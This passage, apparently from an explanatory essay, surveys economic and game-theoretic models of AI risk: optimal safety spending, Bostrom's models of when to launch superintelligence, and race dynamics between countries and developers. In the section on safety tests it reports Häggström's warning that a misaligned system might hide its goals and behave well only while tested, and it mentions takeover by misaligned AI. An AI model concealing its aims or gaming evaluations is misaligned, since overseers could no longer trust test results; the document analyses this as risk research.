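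His main case is more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. In it, the initial risk is 1% and the danger comes in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it.

| Assumptions | Best yearly spending, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
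| A year's income removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people also count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

In the main case, the spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Every row except the last counts only people alive now, so even someone who gives no weight to future generations has reason to spend heavily.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of national income, and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, society should spend nothing if the initial risk is only 0.1%.

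One per cent of American national income is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones told him that the right amount to spend is far larger than what anyone spends now. In his talk slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) calls $100 billion a year easy to justify.

The case for spending much more than today looks good, but the higher figures are less convincing. Nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys, and there are far too few safety researchers to make good use of 15.8% of American income, which is nearly $5 trillion a year. However, most of what the United States "spent" on COVID was economic activity that people gave up, and society could also give up some growth for safety by developing AI more slowly. If AI added one percentage point to yearly growth, delaying it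 by a year would leave incomes about 1% lower in each later year. By Jones's figures, that loss could be worth accepting if the delay made AI much safer.

AI companies have much less reason than society to pay for safety. A company with 10,000 owners and employees pays for all its own safety work, but those people would be only about one in 800,000 of the victims if everyone died. Jones told Gilson that a company may also stay in the race because it thinks that it can't prevent a disaster by slowing down on its own, and that it might be safer than its rivals. He suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

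## Weighing longer lives against extinction risk

Jones's results suggest that premise 5 is most plausible if advanced AI could make lives much longer, not just richer. Bostrom modeled that possibility in 2026, counting only people alive today.

Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient who needs risky surgery exaggerates the urgency. His patient has several months to live without the operation, while the average person has about 40 years left and can wait much longer for a better surgeon.

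### Launching now or never

The simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

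Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom's 97% figure is the level of risk at which the two options give the same life expectancy. He does not call that risk acceptable, although one of his tables is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The calculation assumes that waiting is impossible, that nothing matters except how long existing people live, and that superintelligence would defeat ageing. If superintelligence instead raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

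### Waiting for safer AI

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The drawback is that about 2.5% of people in his model die each year.

Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But the 2.5% of people who die that year would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, so waiting also loses about two points, and the two options are almost equally good. At a 50% risk, waiting would gain five points and lose only 1.25, while at 5% it would gain half a point and lose more than two.

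Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
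|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, people gain almost nothing by waiting if safety research makes very little progress, so it's best to launch even at a 50% risk. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes. Nobody knows how fast the risk would fall, and people disagree about it, so using the model to decide how long to wait requires a guess at that rate.

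Once waiting is an option, the launch threshold depends little on the exact 1,400-year figure, which some readers criticise as arbitrary. If the risk falls by 10% a year, replacing 1,400 years with a million raises the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Using 200 years lowers it to about 15%, and using 60 lowers it to 6%. The case for haste therefore depends on a real treatment for ageing, but not on people living for a thousand years.

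### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom next adds three cumulative refinements. The first is that people often care less about benefits that are far away. If they discount each later year by 3%, 1,400 years of life count as about 33 years and 40 years count as about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much, which favours waiting longer.

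Life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer, which favours launching sooner. If it is much better, discounting the future becomes a reason to launch sooner, because impatient people don't want to put off the better life.

However, this effect has a limit. Suppose life after launch would be infinitely good and the risk falls by 10% a year. With a 3% discount rate, launching immediately is still best only if the risk is below about 34%. Above that, waiting gives people a better chance of living to enjoy the benefits. This is a good argument against the view that AI's benefits are large enough to justify almost any risk.

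Finally, an extra year may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, which is typical in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person should refuse the gamble unless the chance of winning is at least 60%. This risk aversion favours a somewhat later launch. The coefficient is far lower than the 1.5 to 3 that economists often use for money, which is why longer lives can justify much more risk than higher incomes.

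Each row in the table below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The delays come from Bostrom's tables, and the now-or-never thresholds below the first row follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best delay: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
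| 3% yearly discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years lose value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The last column shows why these models are a poor basis for setting a date. When safety research is slow, modest changes in what people value move the best delay from zero to 29 years and back to zero. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He finds a more robust general pattern, in which a low risk favours an early launch and very long delays are best only when the risk is high and falls slowly.

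### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's earlier models assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. His later models add the burst of safety progress that he expects once AGI exists. In his main scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months and 25% a year for the next twelve. After that it falls by 5 or 10% a year for five years, and then by 2% a year.

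On these figures, the first 1.3 years of work on the finished system would almost halve the risk. If AGI existed today and the risk fell by 5% a year after those 1.3 years, the best pause before launch would be about four months for a starting risk of 5%, and 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%. A starting risk of 50% would still be 26% at launch.

The burst of progress also gives people a reason to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, and the risk is 20% today and falls by 5% a year until then. Ignoring discounting, Bostrom's assumptions give an average person these chances of living to see a successful launch:

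| Course | Risk at launch | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|
| AGI now, with no pause | 20% | 80% |
| AGI now, then a pause of 1.3 years | 10% | 87% |
| AGI in five years, with no pause | 15% | 75% |
| AGI in five years, then a pause of 1.3 years | 8% | 79% |

Getting AGI now and pausing afterwards is the best of the four strategies. The extra five years would lower the risk at launch by only about two percentage points, but about 12% of people would die in that time. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach AGI quickly and then deploy it carefully.

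This is an argument for speed but a poor one for racing, because racing makes the pause harder. A leading developer can pause on its own only until a competitor catches up. Bostrom writes that it's unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. Going fast without the pause is barely better than going slowly and pausing, and it would be worse if racing also raised the starting risk from 20% to 22%.

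The models are based on the assumption that hurrying doesn't make the system itself more dangerous. Even if it did, the faster course would remain better until the starting risk reached about 36%, provided developers could be sure of pausing. So on the models' other assumptions, someone who defends fast development has to worry much more about losing the pause than about a modest increase in the starting risk.

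Bostrom also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its true risk. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or an 80% risk. The chance that it's the more dangerous kind falls from 50% to 17% if it passes one test, and to about 4% if it passes a second. Developers should therefore commit to a launch policy based on test results rather than to a fixed date. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, testing shortens the pause by two years because good results justify an earlier launch.

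The tests are useful only if dangerous systems tend to fail them. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its goals and its intelligence, and he thinks current systems are beginning to show the kind of awareness this would require. If a system can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, passing is much weaker evidence of safety than it is in the model.

### Who has most reason to hurry

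An average life expectancy of 40 years hides large differences between people. If the risk falls by 10% a year and only length of life counts, Bostrom's formula gives these delays for people with different life expectancies:

| Expected years left | Best delay at a 20% risk | Best delay at a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | None |
| 40 | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 4 years | 12.7 years |

A woman with six years left to live gains little from waiting a decade for AI to become safer, because she will probably be dead by then, but her granddaughter can wait. Bostrom argues that people whose lives are now poor or miserable also have reason to want AI sooner, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

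Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If the worst-off people gain most from haste, giving their interests extra weight makes the best date earlier. Bostrom argues that although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries because their life expectancy is lower.

This argument depends on premise 3, because the worst off gain from faster AI development only if they are among those who live longer. Bostrom does not address whether they would be.

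He also measures how badly off people are by their prospects without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead measure it by how their lives actually turn out. A five-year-old who dies in an AI catastrophe has had a far shorter life than almost anyone who dies of old age during a delay, so giving extra weight to her loss would favour caution.

### Four ways of counting a lifespan

Prioritarians who include length of life in how well off someone is need to decide how to count it. Bostrom considers four ways.

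Giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours an earlier launch if those people are the old, who have fewer years left, and a later launch if they are the young, who have lived fewer years so far.

Bostrom rejects counting only the years people have already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at 30 without a treatment and at 50 with it. If there is only one dose, he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it merely because she has lived fewer years so far.

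Counting a person's total lifespan avoids this problem. In rich countries, it probably still favours an earlier launch. Medicine will keep improving, so most young people can expect to live longer than today's 80-year-olds will, and the old therefore count as worse off. In poor countries the result is less clear, since many children die very young. If a life-extending breakthrough were coming without AGI, anyone likely to die before it would count as especially badly off, which would strengthen the case for launching early.

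The "full cup" view gives much less reason to hurry. It treats a life of about 70 years as complete, so dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer is hardly a benefit. On this view, most of the value of a 1,400-year life disappears, although superintelligence might still make the years before 70 better. It also gives more weight to the young, because a catastrophe could stop them from reaching 70, while the old have little left to lose. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

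He thinks people find this view attractive because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence. He sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at 70 if medicine restored youthful health. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

The study is good evidence against the claim that life past 70 is worth almost nothing. It is weaker evidence on whether a person's 900th year would matter as much as her 90th. But the case for haste doesn't depend on that, because in the basic model a 200-year life gives almost the same launch threshold as a 1,400-year life.

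### Longer lives without superintelligence

If effective anti-ageing treatments came first, people could wait longer for superintelligence without raising their risk of dying in the meantime. Bostrom estimates that if we became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would involve no more risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

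Smaller medical advances would also strengthen the case for waiting. If ordinary medicine halved death rates today, the launch threshold in the basic model would fall from about 19% to 10%, assuming that the risk falls by 10% a year. The best delay would rise from eight months to 6.6 years if the risk started at 20%, and from 9.4 to 15 years if it started at 50%.

Bostrom also tests a more extreme case, in which death rates fall to the 1,400-year level as soon as AGI exists but before anyone launches it. If AGI existed today with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years if people discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. He doubts that medicine would improve so suddenly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach many people. He thinks a sudden rise in deaths is more likely, for example if systems just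 short of AGI helped people make biological weapons. Doubling the death rate would cut the best pause at a 20% starting risk from 1.3 years to about seven months.

Critics complain that he never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. He models safety research in eight scenarios with changing rates of progress, but his main results assume that death rates stay constant until someone launches superintelligence. Even his simplest result is sensitive to the chance of a breakthrough. If ordinary medicine had a 10% chance of giving existing people the same 1,400 years, the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 87%. A 50% chance would lower it to 49%.

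The benefit of speed depends heavily on these probabilities, so they belong in the main results. A defender can reply that nobody has a reliable estimate of them and that medicine has made slow progress against ageing so far, but that would only justify giving a range.

### Fates worse than death

The models allow for ordinary lives, very long lives, and extinction. Several readers point out that AI could also leave people alive in terrible conditions. A hostile system might keep them captive, or a small group might use obedient AI to rule everyone else permanently. The medical advances that make long lives possible could also prolong suffering greatly.

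Machines that could do all the work would remove the economic reason for enslaving people, but some rulers have also enjoyed dominating or hurting others. Bostrom points out that a takeover by misaligned AI might not kill everyone, so the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could be above his figures for extinction. This makes the gamble look better only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

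Suppose one possible outcome is as bad as a 1,400-year life is good. In the now-or-never model, each percentage point of its probability counts as much as two points of extinction risk, so a 20% chance would lower the highest acceptable extinction risk from 97% to 57%. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are, but leaving them out makes an early launch look better than it should.

### Children, parents and future generations

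People also care about how long others live. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, even if she'd probably die before it. Bostrom replies that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so these wishes roughly cancel out. His reply is reasonable for relatives who are alive today, but it doesn't address the wish that children not yet born have a future, or that humanity survive.

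Bostrom states openly that he leaves out future generations, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". He argues that readers will take away the case for speed, while Bostrom can say he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Defenders answer that philosophers often examine one view at a time, and that Bostrom's earlier work did the same for the impersonal view. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't make the results a guide to policy.

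Defenders also argue that most people care mainly about those already alive. They note that governments spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future, and that birth rates are falling in much of the world. Critics reply that governments also plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years. Both sides could be right, since someone can care much less about future people than about her family and still be horrified by the prospect of extinction.

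Even a modest concern for later generations would lead people to wait much longer before launch. One reader proposed a test in which people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, under the basic model they would launch after 9.4 years, at a 19% risk. Giving up 10% of their life expectancy would let them wait almost 20 years and cut the risk to about 6%.

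### Deaths by chance and deaths for certain

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Critics have focused on this point. In the earlier example, where it was best to launch at a 26% risk, a launch certain to kill 26% of people, about two billion, would score just as highly in the model. Most people would find it monstrous to kill two billion people so that the rest could live for centuries.

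Defenders can reply that the risky launch is fairer, because everyone faces the same chance of death and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. But if a quarter of humanity died, the survivors could still have children and rebuild, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. Anyone who cares about future generations therefore has reason to think the risky launch is worse, even though it seems less monstrous.

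### Consent

Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent, which a surgeon needs before operating on a patient. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of being killed in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

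He offers no survey to support this guess, and people might answer differently if they were dying or believed the long life was really available. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may differ from what would be best for them, for instance because they disagree about how risky AI is or how good life would become. Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who might have lived if AI had come sooner. At most, these replies show that a fair vote would have to offer people a choice between realistic schedules, with the likely deaths from delay shown alongside the risk of extinction. They don't give a company or government the right to take the risk on everyone's behalf.

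## What only the first to build it would gain

A government accused of risking everyone's lives can reply that restraint wouldn't help, because a rival would take the same risk, build advanced AI first and keep the benefits, which would be worse (premise 6). How much worse depends on which benefits go only to the first to build it.

### Benefits that depend on who wins

Many of AI's benefits would exist no matter who built it. A Danish company developed semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, and millions of Americans take it. If a Chinese laboratory used AI to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, American patients could probably buy it, though perhaps later or at a higher price.

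| Benefit | What a country gets if its rival builds advanced AI first |
|---|---|
| New medicines and knowledge | Most of the benefit, perhaps after a delay |
| Cheaper goods and services | Much of the benefit, through trade |
| Profit | Less, though companies in second place can still earn a lot |
| Prestige | Very little |
| Military lead | A loss, because the rival is now stronger |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Possibly the loss of its independence |

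The welfare argument is mostly about medicines and cheaper goods, which give a country little reason to care who builds frontier AI first. Premise 6 depends mainly on military power, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. If a lead makes the United States 50 units better off and China 50 units worse off, both have a reason to race for it, but the world gains nothing in total. Such gains shouldn't count among AI's benefits for humanity unless one side would use its power much better than the other.

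### The case for racing to win

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series. He argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, that China could still build it first, and that the survival of the free world is at stake. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

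This argument doesn't depend on AI curing diseases. If superintelligence were useful only for war, a country that expected its rival to build it would have the same reason to build it first. The argument also doesn't depend on whether ordinary people would share in the gains, so doubts about premise 3 don't weaken it. But it does depend on how likely the rival is to win, and how bad that would be.

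Aschenbrenner also thinks winning could be safer. A country with a healthy lead could use part of it for extra safety work, then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. But ChinaTalk estimates that the American lead is only six to seven months, so it could run out before the safety work is finished.

Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes China wouldn't attack before the United States won, and that Washington could then impose its terms with acceptable losses. It also assumes that the American government would make safety a priority. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States itself. A defender can reply that a Chinese monopoly would be worse. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that an American victory would be safe.

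### How likely a decisive advantage is

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue others without disabling their nuclear weapons, perhaps with a cyberweapon that could destroy their power grids. A "strategic monopoly" would also defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by revealing the location of every submarine or stopping every missile. A country whose rival gained subnuclear dominance would be in a very bad position, but it could still threaten nuclear retaliation if the rival invaded.

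The most plausible route to a strategic monopoly is AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old rate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the leading country could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. A lead might be decisive only if it is large, and rivals could prevent that by stealing the leader's models, training their own on those models' answers, or sabotaging its data centres. Experts generally put AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five would reliably stop the most capable states. A country would also need time to turn better AI into large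 numbers of drones and other weapons.

Very fast self-improvement might overcome these obstacles, but it would also make the developers more likely to lose control, in which case no country would have the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is the most likely result of automating AI research at full speed. If developers lost control in 60% of the cases where AI improved fast enough to give a decisive lead, the expected benefit of such a lead would be at most 40% of what it would be without that risk.

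These are good reasons to think a decisive advantage is far from certain, but they don't make it unlikely enough to ignore. Even a 10% chance of permanent domination by a rival could frighten a government into racing.

Fear of losing can also make very high risks seem acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and worry that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and a 10% risk is more than 33,000 times as high.

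### How the payoffs change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a game that represents the case for racing, in which each of two countries either races or holds back. They then change one number at a time. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of the countries.

| Outcome | Case for racing | Racing is more dangerous | Winning is worth less | Cooperation is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
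| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The starting game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a country 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival races. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, which makes it the dominant strategy. But if both countries race, they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

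**Racing is more dangerous.** The value of a race between the two countries falls from 2 to 1. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful when the race keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result. Better AI does little to speed up treaties and laws, and AI that can find hidden missiles could make nuclear war more likely.

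These are strong reasons to lower the number, but lowering it doesn't change either country's best choice. Racing still gives a country 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and now gives it 1 rather than 0 if its rival races.

**Winning is worth less.** Doubts about a decisive advantage lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race, so with these numbers a cautious government would still race.

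**Cooperation is worth more.** Agreements with inspections and penalties, perhaps backed by the threat of sabotage, raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Holding back is now better if the rival also holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

Whether a country should hold back now depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but taken literally, the numbers imply that a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0, the country needs to be about 85% sure that its rival will hold back. The people who most fear a rival's victory therefore need the most trust before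 holding back.

The changes could also have been more consistent. A country that races alone can lose control of its AI too, so the danger should lower the 4 as well as the 2. If the winner probably can't dominate the loser, the payoff for being left behind should be higher than 0. Raising it to 1 would make holding back as good as racing in the final game, even against a rival that races. Both corrections would strengthen the paper's conclusion.

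Raising mutual restraint to 5 is harder to justify, because a country can choose to hold back but can't create a working treaty alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also admit that threats of sabotage could lead to war and would only delay advanced AI, since chips and algorithms would keep improving. However, their conclusion holds for any value above 3.

### If the rival is certain to race

In all four versions of the game, racing is the best response to a rival that races. Premise 6 would therefore hold even on its critics' numbers if the rival were certain to race whatever others did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no country is certain to do that, so they take no position on how to respond if one were. They add that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which could make it wrong to join even a race already under way.

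Whether a country should join the race would depend on how much danger a second racer adds and how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose the chance of disaster is 15% if only the rival races and 25% if both do, and that joining raises the country's chance of winning, if disaster is avoided, from 10% to 50%. If the country values its own victory at 100 and a disaster at 0, it should join only if it values the rival's victory at less than about 74. If the chance of disaster with two racers were 45%, the threshold would fall to about 39.

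The public evidence doesn't suggest that China's decision is fixed. Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if the US government consistently believed its survival was at stake. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States.

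Public evidence can't rule out a secret Chinese programme, and China could change its plans, perhaps in response to an American decision to race.

### When safety slows a team down

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between teams that can move faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

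A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level is

safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and the highest enmity, the leading team chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If it chose a higher level, the team in second place would prefer to cut its own safety and win. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and if enmity is 0.2 or less, the leading team can be completely safe. Leaders who describe a rival's victory as the end of freedom may therefore make the race more dangerous even if nobody's technology changes.

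More competitors also increase the danger. The chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five, assuming that skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, enmity is at its maximum and no team knows even its own skill.

Surprisingly, information also raises the risk of disaster. The leader is on average a third of a point ahead, and if the two teams learn each other's skill, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a little from being slightly less safe, whereas a team that knows the race is close can see exactly how much safety to give up. This is a reason to worry about monitoring rivals without an agreement to slow down. It isn't a good objection to inspections that enforce such an agreement, because the model doesn't include agreements.

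### The "suicide region"

In the models so far, a greater danger of disaster can at least give players a reason to hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that near the end of a race it gives them none. He first released the paper in December 2025. In his model, two players can each deploy AGI or let the other deploy it:

- V is the value of AGI if it is safe, and π is the chance that it is.
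- D is what each player loses in a disaster.
- I is the cost of deploying.
- S is the loser's share of the prize.

Payoff for deploying first = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Payoff for letting the rival deploy = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π) × D, is the same on both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Deploying AGI first can be a player's better choice even when it expects to lose value by doing so. Suppose two players can each deploy an AGI that has an 80% chance of being safe, and deploying costs 10. If the AGI is safe, the first to deploy gets 25 and the other gets nothing. If it causes a disaster, each player loses 100. A player who deploys first expects to lose 10, while one who lets the rival deploy expects to lose 20. If each player would instead lose 1,000 in a disaster, the expected losses are 190 and 200, so deploying is still the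 better choice.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which players deploy despite expecting a loss. In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when the loss from a disaster is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when the loss is 1,000. A worse disaster widens the region without making players more cautious.

The pressure grows if each player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each believes its own system is 80% safe and the other's only 70%, and a disaster counts as a loss of 100. Each would be willing to deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, so the people who worry most about disaster may have the most reason to hurry. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to change the rewards and penalties. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are mild evidence against this, but they were short.

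The model's main weakness is its assumption that if the first player doesn't deploy, the rival will deploy at once and at the same risk. The first player's choice then doesn't affect the chance of disaster, so the size of the disaster doesn't matter to that choice. But this assumption is the part of premise 6 that most needs an argument.

If the rival might also wait, a large disaster becomes a deterrent again. In the example where a disaster causes a loss of 1,000, suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival waits, and that neither player gains or loses anything if both wait. The expected loss from waiting falls from 200 to 180, which is less than the 190 from deploying.

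Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both players decide whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, while his describes a race already under way. Both can be right, so it matters how close the rivals are to deployment. Tan accepts that a leader that could verify its rival was far behind would be free to put safety first, but he expects the pressure to race to return once both are close to deployment.

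### Who bears the cost of a disaster

Even a developer with no rivals would have too little reason to be careful, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Economists call such harm an externality.

The company discussed earlier has 10,000 owners and employees, who would be about one in 800,000 of the victims if everyone died. If it accepted an extra 0.1% chance of human extinction to raise its expected profit by $10 billion, it could expect ten deaths among its own people. At $10 million per life, that is a loss of $100 million, so the company would still come out $9.9 billion ahead. But the world as a whole could expect eight million deaths, a loss of $80 trillion at the same value per life.

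A developer doesn't keep all the benefits either, which could make it develop useful technology too slowly. But even if this company kept only Nordhaus's average of 2.2%, its share of the benefits would be about 17,600 times its share of the deaths. Unless the expected benefits to the world are enormously greater than the expected harm, the company will want to take far more risk than the world should accept.

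Countries face a milder version of the same problem. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it would suffer about 4% of the deaths in a global extinction, but it might get most of the military benefits of winning. In Tan's example where each player loses 100 in a disaster, a player who counted only its own losses would want AGI to be worth at least 37.5 before deploying it. Someone who counted both players' losses would want it to be worth at least 62.5 before anyone deployed it. Even that higher threshold leaves out the losses of the roughly 78% of people who live outside the United States and China.

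Tan suggests that developers pay a large deposit in advance, because nobody could collect damages after extinction. They would lose it if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To make a player as cautious as someone who counted both players' losses, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a disaster. No company could pay that for an extinction risk, though a smaller deposit would still help. A deposit might not stop a government that expected to dominate the world, since losing the money could seem minor by comparison.

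### What happens when rivals share the prize

Giving the loser part of the prize can also reduce the pressure to race. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. If neither races, each has a 50% chance of winning and the chance of disaster is 5%. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 80% and the chance of disaster to 20%.

If the winner takes everything, holding back is worth 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 and racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, so racing is the better choice.

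If the winner instead gets 60 and the loser 40, holding back is still worth 47.5, because each developer is equally likely to get either share. Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) = 44.8, so it is no longer the better choice. Racing alone is better only if the winner gets more than about 66. With an equal split, winning brings nothing extra, so a developer has no reason to accept any extra danger.

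Sharing can also change the best response to a rival that races. In the table, the assumed chance of disaster is 35% if both developers race.

| What happens | Winner takes 100 | Winner takes 60, loser takes 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| It races alone | 64 | 44.8 |
| Only its rival races | 16 | 35.2 |
| Both race | 32.5 | 32.5 |

If the winner takes everything, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A 60–40 split reverses this, so neither has to trust the other to hold back. The reversal depends on a second racer adding a lot of danger. If the chance of disaster with two racers were only 25%, racing against a rival that races would be worth 37.5, compared with 35.2 for holding back.

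Tan's model gives a similar result. In his example where a disaster causes a loss of 100, the loser must get 40% of the prize before the players become as cautious as someone who counts both players' losses. As the loss from disaster grows, that share approaches half.

Some parts of the prize are much easier to share than others. Companies can share profits, for instance through a windfall clause, but two rivals can't both dominate the world. If dominance accounts for 60 of the prize's total value of 100 and profit for the other 40, splitting only the profit equally leaves the winner with 80. Racing alone is then worth 54.4, compared with 47.5 for holding back, so racing is again the better choice.

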